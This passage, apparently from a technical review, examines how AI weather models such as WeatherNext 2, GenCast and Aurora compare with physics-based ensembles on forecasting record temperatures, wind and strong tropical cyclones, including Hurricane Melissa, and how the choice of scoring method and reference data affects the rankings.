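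*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* extends the method to records by counting only the part of the score beyond the old record. When scored against ERA5, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time, including record rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues had not tested. Its advantage for rain was largest at short lead times. The study also compared the models at each grid cell for values above the 99th percentile of past weather. FuXi was best in 28 per cent of comparisons, GraphCast in 26 and HRES in 19.

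Using ERA5 as truth favours AI models that start from it, although results were broadly similar with HRES's analysis as truth. A more serious limitation is that the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they evaluated. If a cell had one record in 2020 and the model's forecast for that day was its highest of the year relative to the record threshold, the correction can link that forecast to the record after the fact. The test therefore measures whether a model singled out the right days, not whether anyone could have used it to predict a record in advance.

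In real use, the method would have to rely on earlier years. It can assign probability only to values that have already occurred, so it would give every new record a probability of zero, and every model would get the same score. The researchers tested corrections based on data from 2018 and 2019 on Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts for 2020. The ranking largely held for the hottest and coldest 1 per cent of values, where past examples exist. A practical correction for records would need an assumption about how the relationship continues beyond past data.

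### The same forecasts under different scores

In October 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* compared several ways of scoring the same forecasts. Four statisticians, including Zhongwei Zhang, the record study's first author, tested HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on monthly records in 2022. All four models started from the same analysis and were scored against it, so differences in reference data could not affect the ranking as they had for 2020.

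When the researchers looked only at observed records, HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind at all lead times, as in the record study. They then used a weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms and is lowest on average when the forecast is the conditional mean. HRES was clearly worse than all three AI models on this measure at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best.

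Over all lead times, HRES forecast too many heat records and Aurora too few. For every 100 that occurred, HRES forecast about 152 and Aurora about 38. HRES missed 47 per cent of the records that occurred, and 65 per cent of the records it forecast did not happen. Aurora missed 73 per cent, but only 29 per cent of its forecast records were false.

The weighted squared error, like the error on observed records, treats misses and false alarms unequally. If the forecast is 2 K below the old record and the temperature is 2 K above it, the miss adds 4 to the total. If the forecast is 2 K above the record and the temperature is 2 K below it, the false alarm adds 12. False alarms made up 86 per cent of HRES's total for heat, while misses made up 58 per cent of Aurora's. A weather service that considers a missed heatwave worse than a false alarm would not want to choose a model by this score.

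Under the recalibrated score, results were more mixed. HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead after that. Aurora was best for heat at ten days, and both Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times. The models were broadly similar at distinguishing different days, so most of the differences in weighted squared error came from miscalibration.

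HRES's lead at short range is harder to dismiss than the rest of its advantage, because it remains after recalibration and does not depend on looking only at record days. It could come from real information about the coming weather, but the researchers acknowledge that the analysis they used as truth is closely tied to HRES and probably favours it slightly. They suggest repeating the comparison with weather station measurements.

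## Ensemble AI models tested on the records of 2022

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to do poorly on records, as the deterministic ones had. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on the records of 2022. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on record heat, and Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four on record heat, cold and wind. The AI ensembles mostly did better on temperature records, though part of their advantage came from matching the reference data or from raising fewer false alarms. Results for wind were mixed.

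### Scoring a forecast of probabilities

The simplest score for a probability is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the example of a place with an old record of 40 °C and a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecast probability of a record is 84 per cent. If a record occurs, the Brier score is (0.84 − 1)², or about 0.03. If none occurs, it is 0.84², or about 0.71.

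The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes beyond the record. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes this into account. It raises every value below the old record u to u, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applies the ordinary CRPS:

average of |max(X, u) − max(y, u)| − ½ · average of |max(X, u) − max(X′, u)|

As before, y is the outcome, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The table compares the forecast centred on 41 °C with a more cautious one centred on 39 °C, for a day that reaches 43 °C and a day that reaches 38 °C.

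| Forecast | Brier, 43 °C day | Brier, 38 °C day | Weighted CRPS, 43 °C day | Weighted CRPS, 38 °C day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 41 °C | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Centred on 39 °C | 0.71 | 0.03 | 2.84 | 0.01 |

Judging the forecasts only on the 43 °C days would favour the bolder one, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. If these two temperatures are the only possible outcomes, the cautious forecast has the better average threshold-weighted score unless 43 °C occurs more than about 30 per cent of the time. Both scores avoid the dilemma because they use every day and a threshold fixed in advance, so a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities.

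Both studies report skill, the percentage by which a model's average score is lower than the IFS ensemble's. They adjust the scores for the number of forecasts, or members, in each ensemble.

### WeatherNext 2 and GenCast on record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested the operational versions of two Google DeepMind models. GenCast turns random noise step by step into a possible weather map, and different noise gives a different forecast. WeatherNext 2 produces its range of forecasts by randomly varying the network, and its developers trained it on the CRPS. The test used 56 GenCast members, 64 from WeatherNext 2 and 50 from the IFS ensemble. All forecasts started from the European Centre's operational analyses at midnight UTC and ran for up to five days. For the main results, the researchers used HRES-fc0 as truth.

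The researchers also included a statistically corrected version of the IFS ensemble, because weather services rarely issue raw output. The table shows results for record heat. The first and last rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the ranges in the second row cover lead times from 12 hours to five days.

| | Raw IFS ensemble | Corrected IFS ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
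| Brier skill | 0 (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records forecast per 100 that occurred | 68 | 139 | about 105 | 103 |

The last row adds up the forecast probabilities, so ten forecasts of 10 per cent count as one record.

WeatherNext 2's advantage over the physics-based ensemble was about as large for records as for moderately hot days. Its Brier skill was 23 per cent for values above the 90th percentile of past temperatures and 24 per cent for records. GenCast's rose from 16 to 21 per cent. If a lack of comparable local examples were seriously harming these models, their lead should have shrunk as the events became rarer.

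The AI models' advantage over the raw IFS ensemble in forecasting record heat varied widely by region. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill was more than 30 per cent in Asia, while GenCast's was only 1 or 2 per cent in Australia and the southern midlatitudes.

The heatwave of July 2022 is an example of the raw ensemble's misses. London broke its 1979–2017 temperature record on 19 July. Four and a half days ahead, all the models gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the IFS ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low, and even 12 hours ahead all 50 members were forecasting temperatures below the real one. The AI models, especially GenCast, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the real one. However, their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

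### Can users trust the probabilities?

A model can have a good score and still give misleading probabilities. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked tail calibration, which has two parts. Records should occur as often as the forecasts imply, and their margins should be distributed as forecast. For the second part, they calculated

(F(y) − F(u)) / (1 − F(u))

for each record, where F(y) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than y. In the example centred on 41 °C, an outcome of 43 °C gives (0.98 − 0.16)/0.84, or about 0.97. The outcome was thus hotter than 97 per cent of the record temperatures the forecast allowed for. Across many records these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them were near 1, the model would be predicting records but making them too mild, as a soft cap would.

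The AI models passed both parts. Their probabilities added up to nearly the number of records that occurred, and the distribution of margins differed from an even spread by less than two percentage points. This is the most direct evidence against a soft cap in these ensembles, at least for heat measured against HRES-fc0. The raw IFS ensemble predicted too few records because its members were too similar and often too cool.

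### How much of the gap is fixable bias

The correction takes the mean m and variance s² of the IFS ensemble and replaces its members with draws from a bell curve, whose mean and variance are

mean = a + b·m + a seasonal term

variance = γ + δ·s²

Wessel and colleagues fitted the constants to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid cell and lead time. For example, an ensemble might have a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 0.7 °C in a valley where past forecasts were 1 °C too cool and much too confident. Correcting the mean to 39 °C and the standard deviation to 1.2 °C would raise the forecast chance of passing 40 °C from 0.2 to 20 per cent.

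This simple correction improved the raw ensemble's Brier skill on records by 14 percentage points, compared with gains of 24 points for WeatherNext 2 and 21 for GenCast. Fixing systematic errors could therefore remove more than half of the AI models' advantage over the raw ensemble, without any better knowledge of the coming weather. The remaining advantage is still considerable, with WeatherNext 2's Brier score about 12 per cent lower than the corrected ensemble's and GenCast's about 8 per cent lower.

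The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, and the error of its mean on record days was about as small (1.4 to 2.9 K, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 K for the raw ensemble). But both measures cover only days on which a record occurred, and the corrected ensemble forecast 39 per cent too many records. Its bell curve gave too much probability to extreme heat, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

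A correction that represents the tail of the distribution better might close more of the gap. Weather services already use more elaborate methods, and Wessel and colleagues describe their own method as only a stand-in for these. The European Centre has also increased the resolution of the IFS ensemble since 2022, so the current version may do better even without correction.

### HRES-fc0, ERA5 and weather stations

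The choice of reference data changed the rankings of these ensembles, as it had for the deterministic forecasts of 2020. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 occurred in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as truth, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score on records than both AI models at a lead time of three days, but the AI models scored better half a day later, at noon UTC.

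When scored against ERA5, the AI models did worse than the IFS ensemble mostly because of records that exist only in HRES-fc0. Developers had tuned both models on HRES-fc0, and the models gave these records much higher probabilities than the IFS ensemble did. Such forecasts count as hits against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5. Much of the difference was in mountain regions, where ERA5's coarser grid smooths out peaks and valleys. An older GenCast, trained on and started from ERA5 alone, showed the reverse pattern in 2020. It clearly beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5 but not against HRES-fc0.

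So the AI models partly learned the local character of one dataset, the same kind of information the statistical correction supplies. Fitting the correction to ERA5 supports this, because it gave the IFS ensemble a better overall CRPS than both operational AI models when ERA5 was used as truth.

To get around the problem, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. Station measurements feed into both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, but neither AI model trained on them directly. For records, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 10 per cent at three days and 19 per cent at three and a half days, while GenCast had 7 and 16 per cent at the same lead times. Between 50 and 52 per cent of station records exceeded every member's forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS ensemble.

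The station results are the best evidence that the AI ensembles' advantage is real, but they also suggest that it is smaller than the HRES-fc0 results indicated. At three days, WeatherNext 2's skill against the stations was less than half of the 24 per cent it had against HRES-fc0. Its fit to that dataset probably explains some of the drop. Some also comes from the mismatch between a thermometer, which measures one spot, and a forecast, which describes a grid cell up to 28 kilometres across. This mismatch adds errors that no model on this grid can avoid, and it would also explain why even the AI ensembles missed half of the station records.

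The researchers also estimated how the models would score if the disagreements between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 were random mistakes. The AI models did better whichever dataset the researchers treated as the truth. However, the disagreements are concentrated in mountains and along coasts, and the calculation pools all grid cells, so this result adds little to the station check.

### Going further beyond the record

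Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further into the tail, by asking whether the AI models keep their advantage when a record is broken by a wide margin. They measured record depth in units of local variability:

depth = (new value − old record) / s

where s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values over the 43 years from 1979 to 2021. If the old record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 °C, then 43 °C has a depth of 2. For cold records the sign is reversed.

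The study covers land outside Antarctica on a grid of 1.5 degrees, with forecasts 2, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead. The four AI ensembles are WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a smaller, coarser version of GenCast. GenCast-mini has 32 members and the others have 64. The table shows their skill on the threshold-weighted score for forecasts two days ahead, with ERA5 as truth.

| | Training ends | Cold, at the old record | Cold, at depth 2 | Wind, at the old record |
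|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | 2019 | 41% | 20% | 19% |
| U-Cast | 2019 | 38% | 29% | 16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 2021 | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| GenCast-mini | 2018 | 35% | 30% | −29% |

For heat, skill at the old record ranged from 18 to 34 per cent two days ahead and from 2 to 10 per cent ten days ahead. At depth 2, it ranged from 55 to 62 per cent two days ahead and from 26 to 46 per cent ten days ahead. For cold, all four AI models also beat the IFS ensemble at the old record at every lead time, but U-Cast fell slightly behind it at depth 2 at ten days.

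On wind records, ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage over the IFS ensemble at every depth up to 2 and every lead time, but U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 lost theirs for the deeper records at longer lead times. Ten days ahead, both were about 5 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble at depth 2. WeatherNext 2 also forecast more than five times as many of these wind extremes as occurred, so its poor result there was not due to forecasting too few. GenCast-mini was worse than the IFS ensemble throughout, although this is weak evidence about the full-size GenCast.

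Skill on records did not always match skill on ordinary weather. In two-day forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had a wind CRPS almost 20 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble's over all cases, but they did better on wind records.

### Better forecasts of records, or fewer false alarms?

The AI ensembles' growing advantage on heat comes from very few events, so it is not strong evidence that they can go far beyond the record. Of 5,129 heat records in the ERA5 data, only 28 had a depth of more than 2, and a few heatwaves could account for all of those.

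The large skill at depth 2 therefore depends heavily on what the models forecast when no such event occurred. Two days ahead, the IFS ensemble's probabilities added up to about eight times the number of events that occurred, while the AI models' added up to about 0.6 to 2.5 times that number. WeatherNext 2 had 61 per cent skill on the threshold-weighted score, but in the 28 cases when an event did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 18 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble's.

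The same is true of WeatherNext 2 at the old heat record, where its skill was 21 per cent. About 99 per cent of the improvement came from cases without a record. For the other three AI models, 54 to 58 per cent of the improvement came from such cases, so they improved on record days too.

Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since people stop acting on warnings that are too often wrong. But some of the IFS ensemble's false alarms may result from how the comparison was made. The record thresholds come from ERA5, and the newer model behind the IFS ensemble has a slightly different climate, so it may keep forecasting ERA5 "records" wherever its hottest days are always hotter than ERA5's. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that this mismatch may explain part of the AI models' advantage, and especially why that advantage grows with depth.

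With HRES-fc0 as the reference instead, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS ensemble at the old heat record. Their skill still rose with depth and mostly became positive, though there were again few events (21 at depth 2). ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 stayed ahead on cold records at every depth, but only WeatherNext 2 kept a clear advantage on wind records.

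The cold extremes give more convincing evidence of skill on the extreme days themselves. Across the 203 cases beyond depth 2, all four AI models outperformed the IFS ensemble two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score was 0.38 K, compared with 0.74 K for the IFS ensemble. A model with a hard limit near its coldest training value could hardly have scored this well.

### Is an ensemble enough?

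If AI ensembles do better on extremes than single AI forecasts, a simple solution might be to run a deterministic model many times from slightly different starting states. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, using GraphCast, FuXi and a third deterministic model, with four ways of altering the starting state. They compared the resulting 50-member ensembles with the IFS ensemble and the ensemble version of AIFS for August 2022. They defined extremes as values above the 99th percentile, not as records.

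Each ensemble received a score for how well it separated extreme days from other days, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the heatwave in southern China, the AIFS ensemble scored 0.96 one day ahead and the best GraphCast ensemble scored 0.94. Both beat the IFS ensemble at lead times of up to six days. For the floods in Pakistan, the AIFS ensemble beat the IFS ensemble at lead times of up to five days, a rare result for extreme rain. Globally, however, the ensembles made from deterministic models performed worse than both the IFS and AIFS ensembles.

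Almeida and colleagues found that the choice of AI model mattered much more than how they altered the starting state. This fits the averaging argument, because a model trained on squared error still smooths each forecast, however many times it runs. The comparison favours the AI models somewhat, since they started from ERA5, which was also the reference. The score measures only how well a model ranks the days, so a model could score well while giving far too low a probability of extreme heat.

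### Were the records new to the models?

Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, as the record study had. But according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, which includes the June 2021 heatwave that broke records in the Pacific Northwest by several degrees. A June day there in 2022 could therefore be hotter than any from 1979 to 2017 and still much cooler than weather in the training data. Wessel and colleagues do not report how many of their records had already been exceeded in the training data, so their results show that WeatherNext 2 has skill on rare heat, but not necessarily on heat beyond what it was trained on for a given location.

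They also set a separate threshold for each time of day, which lets them include unusually warm nights. A midnight temperature can then count as a record even if the same place reaches it on ordinary afternoons. This is useful for public health, but it is a weaker test of extrapolation than a single threshold for all hours.

The 1979–2021 baseline used by Van Velthoven and colleagues largely solves the cut-off problem. A record in 2022 had to exceed all earlier ERA5 values for that cell, month and pair of daily times, including those from the last years of WeatherNext 2's training. The other three models, whose training data ended two or three years earlier, also beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records against ERA5. Recent training data therefore cannot explain the whole advantage. A small problem remains for WeatherNext 2 because its developers also tuned it on HRES-fc0, which is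 hotter than ERA5 in some places.

The drawback of this cleaner baseline is its coarse grid. A 1.5-degree cell is about 167 kilometres across at the equator, and averaging over it removes many of the most damaging local peaks and smooths out mountains and valleys. This may be why WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble on heat records when measured against ERA5 in this study, but not consistently on the finer grid used by Wessel and colleagues.

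Both studies cover only 2022, the third La Niña year in a row. The equatorial Pacific was relatively cool, and few heat records occurred near the equator. These ensembles have not been tested on records from a strong El Niño year.

Neither group claims to have shown that AI models can extrapolate without limit. Wessel and colleagues write that their results do not rule out limitations beyond the training data, but show that any such limitations did not make the AI forecasts worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a new local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data, so testing extrapolation would require the kind of retraining that Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

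### The record study's authors since then

Zhang and Engelke told Dumé in June 2026 that they were testing recent probabilistic models themselves. They were also developing AI models to forecast extremes better, possibly hybrids with a physical component. No results from those tests, and no direct reply to either October paper, seem to have appeared by early December. Zhang's own October paper on scoring methods covered only deterministic models.

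Their expectation that AI ensembles would struggle with records has so far held up poorly for heat and cold, but better for wind. Messori and colleagues, whose November review excluded preprints, still describe independent evaluations of AI ensembles as largely lacking. They mention conflicting unpublished results on weather outside the training data, and say they would not be surprised if AI models soon improved further.

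## How newer AI models forecast strong cyclones

FourCastNet, the model that failed Sun and colleagues' cyclone test, dates from 2022 and issues a single forecast. Several newer AI models predict cyclone paths better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, and one from Google DeepMind also predicts cyclone strength well. But all of them trained on strong cyclones, like the Full version of FourCastNet and unlike the noTC version, so their success does not show whether they could forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

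### The paths of 178 cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Nathan Chalumeau and colleagues tested three probabilistic models against the IFS ensemble: GenCast, FourCastNet 3 (a new NVIDIA design that has little in common with the 2022 FourCastNet) and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. The test covers 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. Each forecast ran for 15 days and started at least 12 hours before the first official wind report, so the models often had to predict the storm's formation as well as its track.

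Earlier studies mostly checked the average of an ensemble's positions. If half the forecasts take a storm to Florida and half to Mexico, the average lies in the Gulf, where no forecast puts it. Chalumeau and colleagues instead turned the positions into a map of probability density and calculated

track score = −(average of log p(y))

where p(y) is the density at the storm's actual position y. Lower scores are better.

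| Storms | Model | Track score | Better than the IFS ensemble on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 13.31 | 68% of storms |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 13.39 | 58% |
| 2021–2023 | IFS ensemble | 13.49 | – |
| 2025 | FGN | 12.13 | about 90% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational version | 12.55 | 78% |
| 2025 | IFS ensemble | 13.06 | – |

FGN's lead of 0.93 means it typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the IFS ensemble did (e^0.93 ≈ 2.5). GenCast's lead in the earlier years corresponds to a factor of only 1.2. FGN's lead was over an up-to-date IFS ensemble, which by 2025 ran on a grid of about 9 kilometres, half the spacing it had in 2022.

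The 2025 scores cover only the 41 storms that a tracking program found often enough in all three ensembles. On average, the program found a storm in 79 per cent of FGN's forecasts and 66 per cent of the IFS ensemble's, and the scores ignore the forecasts in which it did not find the storm. The researchers also started forecasts only for cyclones that occurred, so a model would not be penalized for predicting storms that never formed.

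The AI models kept their advantage for the strongest storms in 2025, when the IFS ensemble had the worst average track score in every hurricane category. The results for FourCastNet 3 are less reassuring, because its track scores for 2021–2023 got steadily worse from Category 1 to Category 5, while those of the IFS ensemble improved beyond Category 2.

*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of the cyclones of 2023, up to five days ahead, with official storm records. Chalumeau and colleagues cite the January version as showing that GEFS, the American physics-based ensemble, forecast tracks better than the AI ensembles. But in the revised version, from autumn 2026, Google DeepMind's cyclone model has the smallest track errors at most lead times, GenCast is about level with the IFS ensemble, and GEFS is still among the best.

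The TCBench rankings should be read with some caution because the models are not all scored on the same cases. TCBench counts a model's errors only where the model produced a track that matches a real storm, and only the European Centre's AIFS did so more than half the time. A model that finds only well-developed storms may therefore be scored on easier cases than one that also finds weak storms.

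### Well placed but too weak

FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds of the 2025 cyclones at short and intermediate lead times, measured against HRES-fc0. The IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10 per cent. The researchers took the strongest wind in each forecast before averaging, so averaging over different storm positions cannot explain the AI models' underestimates.

A forecast can put a storm in the right place but make it too weak, as happened with the noTC models. Suppose the real winds at four places are 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres per second, and the forecast winds are 16, 24, 32 and 40. Every forecast value is 20 per cent too low, but the strongest wind is in the right place.

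Chalumeau and colleagues used this idea to separate errors in wind strength from errors in location. They compared the area with the strongest tenth of the winds in each model's forecasts with the corresponding area in HRES-fc0. FGN placed the strong winds best at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast and then the IFS ensemble. The physics-based IFS ensemble was therefore more accurate than the two AI models on wind strength but less accurate on location.

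The wind errors are weak evidence of how well the models forecast Category 5 storms in particular. The peak winds in HRES-fc0 averaged only 19.5 metres per second (70 km/h) in this test, because the 15-day forecasts include days before the storms developed and after they decayed.

Older deterministic models have the same weakness. Messori and colleagues describe a study of Hurricane Helene (2024) in which three AI models predicted the path as well as GFS, the conventional American model, but unlike GFS, they underestimated the storm's strength.

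### Wind, pressure and the storm's core

Weak winds might mean that a model has not learned how wind and pressure are related in a cyclone. To check this, Chalumeau and colleagues took the lowest pressure and the strongest wind near the storm from each forecast, ranked the pressures and the winds, and calculated the correlation between the ranks. A value of −1 would mean that a storm with lower pressure always has stronger winds. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for HRES-fc0.

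This result is notable for FGN because its training scores each variable at each place separately and never directly rewards a match between wind and pressure. However, the test is lenient because ranking removes any consistent error. A model whose winds were all 20 per cent too weak would get the same correlation as one with the right winds.

Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of how well Pangu-Weather and Aurora predicted the track, intensity and internal structure of roughly 200 cyclones from 2020 to 2025. Both models predicted tracks well. Aurora's intensities were fairly close to those in ERA5, while Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the most intense storms. But near the centre both models departed noticeably from gradient-wind balance, as FourCastNet had, and both made the inner core too large, especially in strong storms.

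The two findings would be compatible even if they came from the same models. The rank correlation compares whole storms, whereas gradient-wind balance concerns the wind at each distance from one storm's centre. An AI model can correctly give deeper storms stronger winds and still misplace the wind within each storm, which matters for predicting damage and storm surge. Such a model could still forecast a strong storm, as the Full versions of FourCastNet did.

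### Where the weakness comes from

The training data probably explain part of the problem. ERA5 makes cyclones too weak, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the winds and pressures in FGN and GenCast forecasts remained closer to ERA5's than to HRES-fc0's, even though developers had tuned both models on HRES-fc0. They caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 is the cause.

The training method also affects how well a model forecasts a storm's track and intensity. The European Centre's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* tested a model trained like the operational AIFS, with a final stage of forecasts several steps long (rollout). It predicted tracks well but made storms far too weak. When trained without rollout, the model kept most of the improvement in tracks, and its intensity forecasts were about as good as those of the physics-based IFS, or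 better beyond 36 hours.

Developers can also correct a cyclone's predicted strength after the model has run. The European Centre's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI system that uses AIFS's forecast of the storm and the surrounding atmosphere to learn the errors AIFS tends to make. For cyclones from 2025, which were not in the second system's training data, the corrected forecasts were comparable to the leading ones.

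According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather data and official records of the positions and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms. The model therefore predicts a storm's maximum wind directly, whereas Chalumeau and colleagues had to read FGN's peak winds off a map. Its average error three days ahead is around 11 knots. The developers say they do not fully understand how the model predicts intensity so well with a grid spacing as coarse as 28 kilometres.

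In tests by Gomez and colleagues, Google's cyclone model predicted intensity much better than most others. Most of the AI and physics-based models had little or no skill at predicting rapid intensification, which the researchers define as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The only two with meaningful skill were Google's model and Pangu-Weather with a statistical correction, though the researchers expect Pangu-Weather's score to be somewhat inflated.

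These results make it unlikely that AI models inevitably underestimate the strength of cyclones. But the remedies that rely on storm records need examples of strong storms, and by definition those records contain no examples of a gray swan.

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour (295 km/h) and a central pressure of 892 hPa, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The Center later raised its estimate of the peak wind to 190 miles per hour (about 305 km/h), which ties Hurricane Allen of 1980 for the strongest on record in the Atlantic, according to WeatherNation's *Anniversary*.

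Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) states that the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80 per cent confidence five days ahead and nearly 100 per cent three days ahead. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), issued 74 hours before landfall, supports the first figure better than the second. It reports that about 40 of the model's 50 forecasts had Melissa reaching Category 5, much as in the previous runs, so the near-certainty must have come later.

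Melissa was then still a tropical storm with 60-knot winds. The forecaster wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was so uncertain, and predicted a peak of 135 knots, just below Category 5. This official forecast was already at the high end of the guidance, and closest to the average of Google's ensemble. According to Google DeepMind, the Center later forecast Category 5 while Melissa had only Category 1 winds, which it had never done before.

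In a later discussion, the National Hurricane Center noted that both versions of HAFS, the detailed, physics-based American hurricane model, also forecast a Category 5 hurricane shortly before landfall. Google's model stood out because so many of its forecasts showed an extreme outcome so early. Melissa's small size was a difficulty for any model, and the European Centre has asked whether the storm was too small for data assimilation to handle properly, despite plentiful aircraft measurements.

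It takes many 80 per cent forecasts, including those for storms that stayed weaker, to show whether such forecasts are reliable, so the whole season is better evidence than one success. According to Google DeepMind, the Center's annual verification report ranked the company's model first among individual models for both track and intensity in 2025. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, reached a similar conclusion in an analysis reported by Michigan Public (2025).

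Melissa was a gray swan for Jamaica, as the strongest hurricane ever recorded there, but almost certainly not for the AI model. Allen had been as strong in the same ocean, and the world record is far higher, at 345 km/h (Mersereau, 2026, *345 km/h*). The model's training data included nearly 5,000 storms, many of them violent. Its forecast of Melissa is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found when they removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, but it doesn't show what happens when strong storms are missing everywhere.

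The storms of 2026 do not test how AI models forecast unprecedented strength either, because none up to 20 October was stronger than the storms the models already train on. A record number of strong storms would still be a good test of reliability. *Earth Is On Track to Break the All-Time Record for Category 5* (Lapointe, 2026) counted five Category 5 storms by the end of July, ahead of the pace of 1997, which holds the record with 12. In early July, Super Typhoon Bavi hit the western Pacific island of Rota with winds of 285 km/h, one of the strongest landfalls in that region (Mersereau, 2026, *Super Typhoon Bavi slams islands with 285 km/h winds*). The strongest storm of the year up to 20 October was Champi, at 296 km/h, slightly weaker than Melissa at its peak (The Weather Network, 2026, *Super Typhoon Champi is now the strongest storm on Earth in 2026*).

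### The experiment nobody has repeated

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the removal experiment with a newer or probabilistic model. Of the closest studies, the StormGen test withheld rainstorms rather than cyclones, and Hakim and Agrawal created unseen storms from five Atlantic hurricanes without removing anything from a model's training data.

A probabilistic model might still fail, even though it does not forecast an average. In the noTC data, no tropical storm's pressure falls below 988 hPa in the next 12 hours, so a model that matched those data perfectly would give a stronger storm a probability of zero. It would have to go beyond its data to do better, and its training score does not reward that.

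Neural networks never match their data perfectly, though, and the noTC versions of FourCastNet got about 8 hPa past the limit. A few of a probabilistic model's forecasts might go much further. Even if only 5 out of 50 forecasts showed a Category 5 storm, that would be far more useful than the unanimous noTC forecasts for Hurricane Lee. A repeat of the experiment should therefore check the probability of an extreme storm as well as the typical forecast.

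Repeating the experiment with a newer model is now more practical. In August 2026, Google DeepMind released the code and trained weights of its WeatherNext models, including a small version with a 111-kilometre grid. The trained weights can't be used because they already reflect strong storms, but researchers could train the small version from scratch on the Full, Rand and noTC sets. They would have to adjust the pressure limit because cyclones look weaker on the coarser grid. For WeatherNext Cyclones, they would also have to delete the strong storms from the official records, or the model could learn about Category 5 winds from those records.
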